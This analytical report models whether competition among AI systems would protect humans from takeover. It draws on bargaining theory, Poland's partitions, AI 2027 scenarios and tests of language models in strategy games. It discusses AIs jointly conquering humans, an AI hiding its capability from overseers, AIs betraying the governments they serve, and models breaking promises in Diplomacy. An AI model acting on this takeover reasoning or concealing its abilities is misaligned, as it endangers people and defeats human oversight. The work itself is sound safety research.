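Mohseni treats the AI as a single party in these results. When A has a rival B, γ may understate the harm that humans can do to A, because it measures A's lost output but not its lost strength relative to B. If humans destroy 2% of A's strength, A's chance of beating B falls from 50% to 48.5% at m = 3, and to 45% at m = 10. Rivalry therefore gives weak humans somewhat more leverage when small leads are decisive. But that leverage also disappears if the damage becomes a tiny fraction of A's strength.

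### Whether an AI would spare what it hardly needs

The growth that makes human resistance unimportant may also make human holdings unimportant. Suppose A and B each start with 100 units of strength and double every year without touching those holdings, which would add 20 units to A's strength. After five years, A and B each have 3,200 units. Taking the holdings would then raise A's chance of beating B from 50% to only 50.5% at m = 3, even if taking them used up none of A's strength.

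Barnett (2024) makes a similar argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom* about whether AIs with legal rights would harm humans. In the short run, Barnett expects humans to control so much of the physical world that an attack would backfire. Later, humans would be easier to harm, but AIs would have less reason to harm them. Barnett compares humans at that stage to today's hunter-gatherers. Other people could easily destroy these groups but have no need to, because the groups rarely get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to fight them.

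The comparison works better for threats than for resources. States have often taken hunter-gatherers' land because they wanted it, although its owners were no danger to them. Barnett considers the related objection that AIs might treat humans as humans treat wild animals, which die when people clear forests for other purposes, but replies that humans can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their abilities to keep up. AIs might also adopt norms that protect the weak, since each could one day be weaker than its successors.

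This last reason applies only if there are several AIs, or if new ones may arrive. Suppose A gives up 1 unit by sparing humans, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will later be at the mercy of a stronger AI, with 100 units to lose. The norm is worth keeping if it raises A's chance of keeping those units by at least 10 percentage points. It may not raise it that much, because a future AI could protect other AIs and still take what humans have.

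A commenter on Barnett's post objects that norms survive among people because most people want to follow them. Among AIs that didn't want to, the commenter argues, a rule would last only if somebody could enforce it against any group that wanted to break it. The commenter adds that, as in the bargaining model, humans would get less and less from a negotiated peace as war became safer for the AIs, and eventually nothing.

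In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects a stronger version of the optimistic view, that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so an AI that left a gap for Earth's sunlight would give up that fraction of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, but he wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. Likewise, an AI that doesn't care about humans would have no reason to leave the gap.

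Trade wouldn't necessarily help. AIs might gain by leaving some jobs to people, as in the example of zinc production, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on. As Yudkowsky points out, European settlers could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading for what they produced on it.

Yudkowsky argues against the hope that AIs will want only a modest amount and then stop. He says a developer whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. With many AIs, the hope fails if even one of them wants more.

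Yudkowsky's argument shows that the small size of human holdings is no reason for an uncaring AI to spare them. Whether taking them is worthwhile still depends on c. If taking Earth's sunlight by force used up a billionth of A's strength, A would lose about twice what it gained. Competition with B would barely change this, because gaining one part in 2.2 billion would raise A's chance of victory by only about one in a billion, even at m = 10. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example doesn't need force. Leaving a gap in its collectors for Earth's sunlight takes effort, and without the gap Earth goes dark as a side effect.

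A little concern for humans could be enough for an AI to spare them if doing so takes almost none of its resources, and Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would spare them if it wanted to. Mohseni replies that an AI with insatiable goals may value each unit of resources more as it becomes more capable, so giving up even a small share remains a real sacrifice. Moderate concern may be enough if the AI's goals can be satisfied, or if human needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow.

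Competition among AIs could also remove those that spare humans. In another part of Mohseni's model, AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that leave something for humans grow more slowly than those that leave nothing. Penalties can prevent this if the expected penalty for leaving nothing is at least as large as the share that the other AIs leave for humans. If that share is 20% and monitors catch half of the offenders, each offender caught has to lose 40% of its resources. If the share is 0.1%, a penalty of 0.2% is enough at the same detection rate. Small penalties would therefore be enough to protect small human holdings, provided that somebody with power over the AIs wanted to protect them.

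### Three stages compared

An example with three stages combines the effects of growing capability. In the first, humans own a lot that A and B could use, but conquering humans uses up more than it adds. In the second, conquest takes few resources and machines can run more of what they capture. In the third, conquest still takes few resources and human holdings are the same size, but A and B have grown fifty-fold.

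Suppose A and B will stay at peace unless B attacks while A is busy with the conquest. A war between them would destroy a fifth of everything, and the winner would take the rest. A sends 20 units against humans in the second and third stages, and m is 3.

| Stage | Strength of A and B | g | c | A's chance of beating B after the conquest | Conquest pays if B's chance of attacking is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
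| Costly conquest, valuable holdings | 100 each | 20 | 25 | 46.2% | Never |
| Cheap conquest, valuable holdings | 200 each | 40 | 4 | 62.2% | 36% |
| Cheap conquest, minor holdings | 10,000 each | 40 | 4 | 50.3% | 1.7% |

In the first stage, A weakens itself even if B does nothing. In the second, A gains 36 units if B holds off. If B attacks, A fights with 180 units against 200 and has a 42.2% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.422 × 0.8 × 400 ≈ 135 units, 65 fewer than it started with. The conquest is therefore worthwhile unless the chance of an attack is above 36 / (36 + 65) ≈ 36%. B would have little reason to attack, because it already has 200 units and could expect only 185 from the war.

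In the third stage A still gains 36 units, but it would lose about 2,000 if the conquest led to war, so it should hold back if there is even a 2% chance of war. The deterrent is now how much A and B could lose by fighting each other, rather than human resistance, which uses up less than a thousandth of A's strength. B would still have no reason to start a war deliberately, so this protection depends on the risk of a misunderstanding, or on other AIs that punish attacks on humans. If A is sure that nobody will respond, it gains by taking the holdings, as Yudkowsky would expect.

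The fear that a rival will move first is also strongest in the second stage. If B conquers the holdings while A waits, A's chance of winning a later war rises to 53.8% in the first stage, because B has weakened itself. In the second stage it falls to 37.8%. In the third it falls only to 49.7%, so A has little reason to hurry. As capability grows, rivalry could therefore protect humans at first, then endanger them, and later matter much less.

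The length of the second stage would depend on whether conquest becomes easy before human holdings become minor. Software can improve within months, but power stations and factories take years to build. Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 GW of new US data centres by 2032 and about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032 in these and later projects. The world generates about 3,500 GW of electricity on average. Even if the power that AI chips need doubled every year from 10 GW, it would take more than eight years to match that output. AI systems could therefore become capable of conquest while humans still owned most of what the systems needed.

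Some developments could shorten this stage or prevent it. Robots that build other robots might let AI actors outgrow human industry within a few years. Humans could also use AI systems in their own defence, which might keep c high until human holdings no longer mattered much. But humans might not notice in time that c was falling. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its capability, whether or not it cares about humans, as long as hiding is not too burdensome and is likely to work.

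## Rivals that divide human resources, and humans as allies

So far, A and B have acted separately, each guessing what the other would do. They could instead agree to conquer humans together and share what they take. This agreement would remove much of the protection humans get from rivalry, because neither AI would have to fear falling behind the other while it fought humans.

### Why a proportional split leaves neither rival behind

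Suppose A has 60 units of strength, B has 40, and human holdings would add 20 more to whoever takes them. If A takes 12 units and B takes 8, they end with 72 and 48, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2. A's chance of beating B therefore stays at 77.1% under the ratio formula with m = 3, which this section uses for every chance of victory unless stated otherwise. A's chance would rise to 88.9% if it took all 20 units and fall to 50% if B took them all.

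The two AIs can split the losses in the same ratio. If the conquest uses up 10 units and A supplies 6 of them, the two end with 66 and 44, which is still 3 to 2. Neither AI then has a reason to refuse based on relative gains.

A deal can also make conquest attractive to both AIs by avoiding duplicated effort. In the earlier seizure game, two equal rivals each used up 15 units trying to take holdings worth 20, and both ended 5 units worse off. If one joint attempt is enough, they use up 15 units between them and gain 2.5 each.

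If even a joint conquest uses up 25 units, though, each AI loses 2.5 units on an even split. They would do better to agree to leave humans alone, and they could enforce that agreement with the same monitoring that could enforce a division. The ability to make reliable deals therefore makes rivals more dangerous to humans when joint conquest adds more strength than it uses up, and less dangerous when it adds less.

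### What the deal requires

A and B would first need to agree on how strength affects the odds of winning. The 12–8 split keeps the odds unchanged only if they depend on the ratio of strengths. Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, with k = 0.03, they depend on the gap instead. The split widens that gap from 20 units to 24, which raises A's chance of winning from 64.6% to 67.3%. Only an equal split would keep the odds unchanged under this formula. A could therefore sincerely ask for 12 units and B for 10, although there are only 20 to share. The same dispute would arise if both accepted the ratio formula but B believed itself to be as strong as A.

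Disagreements of this size need not prevent the deal. As in Powell's explanation of relative gains, B can accept a slightly smaller share if war would be too destructive for A to benefit from its extra strength.

Each AI also has to trust the other during the conquest. Suppose A has promised to send 12 units against humans and B has promised 8. If both keep their promises, A has 48 units left at home and B has 32, and A's odds of beating B stay the same. If B sends its 8 units and A sends none, A has 60 units against B's 32, and its chance of beating B rises to 86.8%.

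Whether A would use this opportunity depends on how much a war would destroy. When B's whole force is at home, A does better to stay at peace and keep its 60 units if war would destroy more than about 22% of the combined 100. When 8 of B's units are away, that threshold rises to about 31%. If war would destroy 25%, then, A would gain by attacking B while the two are conquering humans together, but not while B's whole force is at home.

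The order in which they receive their shares matters for the same reason. If A collected all 12 units before B got any, A would have 72 units against 40 and an 85.4% chance of winning a war. Dividing the resources over five rounds, with 2.4 units for A and 1.6 for B in each, would be safer, because A could never raise its chance above 79.2% by taking its part of a round and then breaking the deal. But this works only for resources that they can hand over in small pieces. They could divide a fleet of trucks more easily than an electricity grid's control system.

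A third AI, C, may also object. If C has 50 units and gets nothing from the 12–8 split, its chance of beating A falls from 36.7% to 25.1%. C then has a reason to demand a share, to attack while the others' forces are away, or to help humans resist.

### When the weakest party can survive

With three or more parties, what each can keep depends on which of them would ally. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, modelled states that want both to survive and to gain resources. In their model, any coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the other states and divide their resources among its members.

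In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter, requiring that shares of wealth and power change only when some economies grow faster than others. With only the first kind, a state can be sure of surviving and still lose much of what it owns.

In the model, a state can guarantee its survival if and only if it is pivotal, meaning that its support turns some losing coalition into a winning one. The table applies this test to humans in two cases, with 100 units in total.

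| Shares | Coalition | Without humans | With humans | Do humans change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 45, B 45, humans 10 | One AI | 45, loses | 55, wins | Yes |
| A 45, B 45, humans 10 | Both AIs | 90, wins | 100, wins | No |
| A, B and C 30 each, humans 10 | One AI | 30, loses | 40, loses | No |
| A, B and C 30 each, humans 10 | Two AIs | 60, wins | 70, wins | No |
| A, B and C 30 each, humans 10 | Three AIs | 90, wins | 100, wins | No |

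Humans are pivotal in the first case, although they are by far the weakest party. Suppose A and B threaten to eliminate them and take 5 units each. Humans can respond by immediately giving A 5 units, which leaves A with 50, B with 45 and humans with 5. A now has as much as it would have gained by attacking, so it prefers the gift if an attack would use up any strength. B cannot safely offer A more, because that would give A over half of all resources and let it defeat B next. For the same reason, B will not help A take the remaining 5 units, so humans survive with half of what they had.

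In the second case, humans might offer to help A and B defeat C and let them keep all 30 of C's units, which would leave A and B with 45 each. But A and B could defeat both C and humans without help and have 50 each. Humans can never offer more than that and still keep something.

The number of AIs can matter more than humans' share of resources. With an even number of equally strong AIs, humans are pivotal with any share at all, because they can break a tie between two equal halves. With three equal AIs, humans need at least 25% of all resources to be pivotal, and with five they need about 17%.

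These sharp boundaries come from the rule that the larger coalition always wins, which is like setting m extremely high. At m = 3, human support raises A's chance of beating B from 50% to 64.6% in the first case. In the second case, it raises A and B's chance of beating C only from 88.9% to 92.7%. But if C stayed out of a war between A and B, human support would raise A's chance from 50% to 70.3%, so humans could be useful allies without being pivotal.

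A pivotal position can also be nearly worthless. If A and B each grew from 45 units to 1,440 while humans stayed at 10, humans would still be pivotal under the strict rule. But at m = 3, their support would raise A's chance of beating B only from 50% to 50.5%, so neither AI would offer humans much for it.

The gift that saves humans in the first case is also risky, because if humans misjudge A's strength and A ends up with 51 units, it can defeat everybody. Humans also need to act together, since A and B have less reason to compete for human support if some human groups would refuse to change sides.

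A party that isn't pivotal might still survive if others enforce a rule against conquest. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook analyse both the balance of power and collective security without assuming that an outside authority enforces agreements. Under collective security, states unite against any attacker. If A attacked humans in the three-AI case, B and C could oppose it with 60 units against its 30. Collective security would fail if B preferred a share of the humans' resources to enforcing the rule.

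### Disputes over policies and over goods

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, states compete for resources that one of them can own. Gallop instead models a dispute in which three parties have to live with a single policy. All three know one another's strength, preferred point on a scale of policies, and what each would lose by fighting. The starting proposal is the one most likely to keep the peace, and all parties keep their promises. Each party can accept the proposal or attack, and the winner of a war sets the policy.

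Earth's temperature could be such an issue for AIs and humans. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (coldest) to 1 (hottest), A wants 0 so that its computers are easy to cool, B wants 1 so that its factories can release as much heat as possible, and humans want 0.5. All three are equally strong, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.125 and B's by 0.1, as in one of Gallop's examples.

If A fights humans alone, it has an even chance of getting a temperature of 0 or 0.5. It would miss its goal by 0.25 on average and lose another 0.125 from the fighting, so it would rather attack than accept a temperature above 0.375. By similar arithmetic, B would rather fight A than accept anything below 0.4, so no temperature is acceptable to both.

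B can still prevent the war by being ready to join it on the humans' side. If A expects to fight both humans and B, it will accept anything up to 0.625, so peaceful settlements exist between 0.4 and 0.625. Humans get roughly the climate they want because B would not let A impose its own.

In another of Gallop's examples, the middle party is three times as strong as either of the others and wants a policy close to the one A wants. If humans are that party and want 0.1, A will accept at most 0.36 even when it expects B to intervene. B still insists on at least 0.4, so it attacks A. Humans stay out because they would lose too much by fighting, but they have an even chance of getting the temperature B wants.

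Such wars are uncommon in the model, occurring in about 1.1% of the roughly 6.9 million combinations of preferences, strengths and costs that Gallop simulated. War was more likely when preferences were further apart and less likely when strengths were more unequal. In data on real military disputes, about 15% of those with more than two parties escalated to war, compared with 2% of those with two. That difference may exaggerate the effect of extra parties, because serious disputes draw in more states.

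Gallop finds that when three parties bargain over goods that each can keep for itself, some division is always better for all of them than war, provided they have full information and can make reliable promises. Suppose A, B and humans have 45, 45 and 10 units, each would lose 5 by fighting, and chances of victory are proportional to strength (m = 1). A three-way war is then worth 40 units to each AI and 5 to humans. That totals 85 of the 100 units, so a peaceful division can share out the other 15 to make everyone better off than in a war. Humans might still get little more than 5 units, in which case this would be another peaceful bargain that leaves them with less than they started with.

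Debraj Ray, an economist whose work Gallop cites, reached the opposite conclusion, that disputes over goods are more likely to lead to conflict than disputes over shared policies. Alliances are one possible reason. If three parties are equally strong, any two of them have an 88.9% chance of defeating the third. To keep the peace, each pair needs a combined share at least as large as it could expect to win by fighting. No division gives all three pairs enough unless war would destroy at least a quarter of the total. For humans, peace over divisible resources may therefore depend on whether two AIs can trust each other enough to fight on the same side.

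### The partitions of Poland

Gallop mentions the division of Poland among Prussia, Austria and Russia as an example of a dispute over goods, which the policy model does not fit. It is also a clear case of rivals agreeing to share a weaker neighbour. Russia dominated Poland by the 1760s, and its victories over the Ottoman Empire then alarmed Austria so much that Austria and Russia might have gone to war. Frederick II of Prussia pushed for all three powers to take Polish land instead.

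When Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland in 1772, they agreed that their gains should be equal, but then had to argue about what counted as equal. Russia took the largest area, about 92,000 square kilometres, while Austria took the most people, more than two million. Prussia took only about 36,000 square kilometres, but this land connected two separate parts of Prussia and gave it control of trade on the Vistula. Their different needs probably made the bargain easier, since each could value its own share more than its rivals did.

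Poland survived the first partition with about 70% of its territory. Since 1717 it had limited its army to 24,000 men, while Prussia alone had more than 150,000, so it was probably too weak to be pivotal. It looked for an ally, and in 1790 Prussia promised by treaty to help Poland if another power attacked it. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. Austria received nothing that time, but it joined them in dividing what was left in 1795.

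The case supports the argument that rivals who distrust one another can still share out a victim. The three powers quarrelled over their shares but did not fight each other for them. The case also shows how little an alliance may protect the weaker ally. Prussia had a reason to protect Poland from Russia only until Russia offered Prussia some of the land. Similarly, A might defend humans against B until B offered A a share of what humans own.

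This deal may have been easier than one between AIs would be, because it divided land. Each power could see where its neighbours' soldiers were, and a province could not be copied or hidden. Computing power is harder to count, and a small improvement in software could change the balance after A and B had settled their shares.

### Spanish rivals and their local allies

Conquerors have also succeeded while fighting each other. In 1520, while Hernán Cortés was occupying the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, the governor of Cuba sent about a thousand men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast with a few hundred men and left a small garrison behind. In his absence the garrison massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. Soon after Cortés returned, the Spaniards had to flee, and hundreds of them died.

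The rivalry between Hernán Cortés and Pánfilo de Narváez left the Spaniards in Mexico vulnerable for a time, and the Aztecs nearly destroyed Cortés's expedition. But Cortés had defeated Narváez and recruited most of his men, so the rivalry also brought him reinforcements. He captured Tenochtitlan in August 1521. In Peru, the followers of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro fought a civil war only a few years after invading the Inca empire. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, but the Spaniards kept most of the country.

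The army that took Tenochtitlan had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that had suffered under Aztec power. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this conquest as an analogy for AI in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025. The defence officials in their story worry less about what an AI could do alone than about what it could do with enemies of the United States.

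The Spaniards were pivotal in the same way as the 10 units between two blocs of 45. An AI could be in that position while humans still own most of the world's resources. If two groups of countries fear each other more than they fear A, each may offer A computing, weapons and authority in return for help. If A joins one group, B might ally with the other, and the rivalry between the AIs would then also make it harder for humans to unite.

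The comparison has limits. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and more Spaniards kept arriving by sea. The Spanish factions also recognised the same king, who could judge their disputes, whereas rival AIs may have no common authority.

Tlaxcala kept its own local government and won privileges from the Spanish crown, but it lost its independence. The case with shares of 45, 45 and 10 suggests how an ally could avoid that. If A and humans defeat B, they can divide B's 45 units. If A takes more than 5 of them, it will hold over half of everything and can eliminate humans next. To prevent this, humans would have to take at least 40 units and be able to defend them. If they cannot expect to get that many, they are safer helping B survive than helping A win.

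### The deals in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, and rival AIs make a deal in both. The scenario illustrates a possibility but is not evidence for it, because its authors chose what would happen. It is useful here mainly because it explains how two AIs that don't trust each other might enforce an agreement.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a US system named Agent-5 and a Chinese system named DeepCent-2 both have goals that their developers never intended. They persuade their governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries but actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. Humans live comfortably for a while, but they own land that its growing industry could use, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost all of them.

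In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the US system, Safer-4, serves the committee that oversees it. The Chinese government's AI, DeepCent-2, betrays the government by secretly offering Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs divide outer space according to their power, so Safer-4 gets most of it. DeepCent-2 cares so little about the people it is meant to serve that it would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of space. Americans do well because a powerful AI bargains for them.

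Under both deals, the two sides replace their old chips at the same pace with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of the chips have been replaced, it has to fight the new chips in its own data centres as well as everything its rival has. If each side began with 50 units, the side that breaks the deal still controls 35 and faces 15 + 50 = 65, which gives it a 13.5% chance of winning.

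The same mechanism is much weaker at the start. With 5% of the chips replaced, a side that broke the deal would have 47.5 units against 52.5 and a 42.5% chance of winning. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest replacing the most important chips first, so that a side would lose a lot by breaking the deal fairly early.

The later scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which two misaligned AIs bargain with one loyal to the United States, describes a slower and more painful start. Making enough of the new chips takes most of a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, because inspectors can check both measures in person. Data centres can restore the connections once they have tamper-resistant devices that show auditors whether a server is training AI, and the rest of the computing gradually comes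 back online. The loyal AI would probably win a war, but it accepts only a quarter of outer space, partly to prevent the deaths a war would cause. If A cared about human lives and B did not, B could use A's concern to demand a larger share.

*AI 2027 Response* questions whether the AIs would trust a jointly built successor. An AI's values may be so bound up with the rest of its network that nobody can extract them and put them into a new system. Two rivals might then prefer to fight. If they are equally strong and war destroys 20% of everything, fighting is worth 40% of the total to each. A successor that faithfully served both would be worth 50%, so each should agree to build it only if it is at least 80% confident that the successor would do so. Otherwise it gets more, on average, from war. (This assumes that an unfaithful successor would be worth nothing to either.)

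*AI 2027 Response* suggests that the rival AIs might instead agree to a lottery in which the loser is eliminated. Each would have an even chance of controlling everything, without fighting a destructive war or having to trust a new AI's values. But the loser would have to keep its promise when it had nothing left to gain. "Whether AI systems would act as rivals" discusses whether AI systems could make such commitments.

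## Whether AI systems would act as rivals

Rivalry would deter AI systems from seizing power, or push them to seize it first, only if they have different goals and fear one another's power. Either condition might not hold. An AI might want so little that extra resources are useless to it, and thousands of AI systems might act as one.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Suppose an AI wants to run as many factories as possible. Its hundredth power station is worth as much to it as its first, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed 49% share. Other goals have diminishing returns. For example, an AI that wants to keep one museum in good repair has little use for a second power station.

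Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns. In its main example, wealth of w dollars is worth

1 − e^(−0.01w)

to the AI, which never exceeds 1 however rich the AI becomes. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing vast wealth and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Humans offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. It then prefers to cooperate for any payment of $394 or more. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of what it could win by rebelling.

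The method works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If A were 95% sure of defeating humans and 90% sure of being paid, no sum would be enough. The method can also fail if the AI is too easily satisfied. If $10 gave it nearly everything it wanted, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Modest goals may therefore prevent a risky war against humans without preventing small thefts that are likely to succeed.

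A rival can make even a satisfied AI want more strength. Suppose A needs only 10 of its 100 units to get everything it wants, but B is equally strong, has insatiable goals and is about to attack. At m = 3, A has a 50% chance of survival, which would rise to 57.1% if a conquest raised its strength to 110. A doesn't want to be first and has no other use for the extra units, but it values relative strength as protection, for the reasons Powell gives for states.

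This motive is weaker if an attack is unlikely. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will attack, conquering humans lowers A's risk of destruction from 5% to 4.3%. But if the conquest had even a 2% chance of provoking an otherwise avoidable war that A had even odds of losing, it would add about one percentage point to that risk, and A would be safer leaving humans alone. An AI that already has what it wants should be more careful to avoid such gambles than an insatiable one. But it also needs to know what its rivals want, and B could pretend to be satisfied while it prepared to attack.

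### Whether copies would count as separate actors

Copies of one model can have identical goals and still be rivals. If each copy wants to control more factories itself, it has a reason to take them from the others. That reason disappears if every copy just wants the world to contain more factories, because a new factory then serves all of their goals, whichever copy controls it.

Forethought considers two extreme cases. If a copy of an AI system doesn't care whether it or another copy gets $5, humans could secure the cooperation of all the copies by paying just one. If each copy cares only about its own payments, humans would have to pay every copy. Forethought recommends paying every copy because nobody knows which case would apply.

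A simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) shows how similar agents can become enemies. Its selfish agents were told to value their own survival and reproduction, but they were not told to attack one another. In one run with scarce resources, a selfish agent concluded that another was its most dangerous competitor because they were the same type. It attacked the other agent repeatedly, although its victim never fought back, and a coalition of agents with moral instructions later eliminated the attacker. This is a single case, and the instruction to value reproduction may have encouraged the agent to see its own type as competition. Still, it is a reason not to assume that similar systems will form one bloc.

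The number of separate actors affects how well rivalry deters conquest. In an earlier example, five rivals with a 5% chance each of attacking during A's exposure window gave a 22.6% chance of at least one attack. If those five ran copies of only two models, and copies of the same model always acted together, the chance would fall to 9.8%. However, an attack by several systems at once would be harder for A to survive.

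### Commitments that humans cannot make

Rivals with different goals might still avoid fighting if they could trust each other's promises. People can sign treaties, but they cannot let others inspect their minds. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, argues that advanced AIs may have better ways to make their promises credible. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of an AI that sends a subagent to negotiate under instructions the other side can audit. An AI might also train a successor to have a particular goal and let its rival check the result with tools that interpret neural networks.

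In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni describes two AIs that will bargain over a resource. Each chooses a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. Before choosing, an AI can partly commit itself, for example by ruling out any share below 50%. It can also decide whether to learn its rival's commitments. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise each follows its fallback plan, which may be war.

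These programs can respond to each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, A could commit to cooperate if and only if B has made the same commitment. B then gains nothing by choosing a program that cheats, because A's program would detect it and defect. Such commitments could also prevent the attack in the ten-round bargaining example, because the rising side could bind its successors to an even split.

Language models can already read simple programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. An error rate of 12% to 16% is high for an AI whose survival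 depends on the answer, and a neural network is much harder to read than a short program.

Programs can also mislead. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs to play against each other, the agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code, though they did not score much better than their opponents. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analysing opponents' code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

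### Why the commitments might fail

Fully reliable commitments could still lead to war. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

An AI could avoid this by looking at its rival's program before choosing its own. But DiGiovanni points out in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that the rival's program may demand more from an AI that has looked. The rival has a reason to include such a rule, because an AI that looks first is probably willing to adapt.

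Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and war would leave each with 35 on average. If B looks at A's program first, the program demands 55 and B gets 45. If B instead commits to demanding 60 without looking, it gets 60 if A yields and 35 if A doesn't. Committing blindly is better for B if A is more than 40% likely to yield. If each AI thinks there is an even chance that the other will yield, both will commit blindly and end up at war.

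B could instead use a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible, but A then has a reason to demand more from any program that does this. DiGiovanni also doubts that advanced AIs would avoid the problem by reasoning alike. Two AIs could accept the same theory of rational choice but have different evidence or model the situation differently, so neither could safely infer the other's choice from its own.

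One remedy is to make failed bargaining less destructive by having A and B agree in advance to simulate a war and accept the result. With even odds, the simulated war would be worth 50 units to each instead of 35, because it would destroy nothing. DiGiovanni calls this a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

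DiGiovanni thinks such agreements are probable but not certain. Each AI may worry that the other will demand more once disagreement would do less harm, and they may prefer different versions of the agreement. Developers could also prevent an agreement by accident. If they prohibited an AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war killed all humans, nobody could approve a change that would make later bargaining safer.

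*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) also leaves out a lot that matters in a multipolar balance. It assumes that commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time. It does not represent concern for reputation, although an AI that broke a promise to one party might later need another to trust it.

### What better commitments would mean for humans

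Reliable commitments would help A and B keep a pact to leave humans alone, but would also help them keep a pact to conquer humans jointly. Joint conquest would bring each a net gain of 2.5 units in the seizure game, so they would prefer to leave humans alone only if trade or other benefits from free humans were worth more than that to each.

Two AI systems might find it easier to make a deal with each other than with humans. They could audit each other's instructions, but neither could audit a government's future decisions, and humans might be unable to verify what the AIs had promised. Humans might therefore have trouble joining a pact that protected them.

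Some commitments would protect people regardless of what the AIs wanted from them. If one AI, A, cares about humans, another, B, could threaten them to get concessions from A. DiGiovanni describes how surrogate goals could deflect such threats. A could design its successor to care slightly more about some worthless object than about the people B might threaten, while conceding no more to threats than before. B would then have a reason to threaten the object instead, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody.

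### Language models in games with several players

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how language models respond to the risk of being attacked first. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking while the others did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every version.

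| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars with one attacker | Wars with several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 52 of 80 (65%) | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81%) | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents who know the last period | 80 of 80 (100%) | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 34 of 80 (43%) | 27 | 7 |

Adding a third agent would make war more common even if each agent were no more likely to attack, because one more agent could start a war. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49% with two agents to 62% with three. Nearly all the wars between two agents began in the first period, before either agent could learn from the other's behavior.

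Messages made mutual attacks much rarer but did not reduce one-sided attacks. Some agents proposed useful rules, such as announcing any attack one round in advance, but nothing enforced them. Non-binding promises may therefore reassure two rivals that fear each other but do little to stop one that is determined to attack.

The models differed widely. Sonnet started no wars in the basic game, but 30% of its games with three agents ended in war. Across all four versions of the game, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier tournament in which OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and Gemini was ruthless. A company's models can therefore behave differently from one game or generation to the next. Adding agents does not always increase rivalry. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found little change in competitive behaviour when debating groups grew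 from four models to ten.

The board game Diplomacy is a better test of alliances. Seven powers negotiate in private, then issue orders to their armies at the same time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play France against six copies of a smaller model. For each model tested, another model reviewed eight games to identify France's promises and check whether France kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%.

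The four models tested broke 10% to 30% of their promises not to interfere, but 60% to 78% of their promises to attack together. If AI actors behaved similarly, a pact to leave humans alone might be more reliable than a pact to conquer them. But a player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, whereas a joint attack requires correct orders at the right time. These models often issued invalid orders, so failures to attack that looked like betrayal may have been mistakes.

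Duffy and colleagues also found that most models became more hostile to everyone else as they gained territory. An actor may therefore see more enemies as it grows stronger, although in Diplomacy the other players have good reason to unite against a leader.

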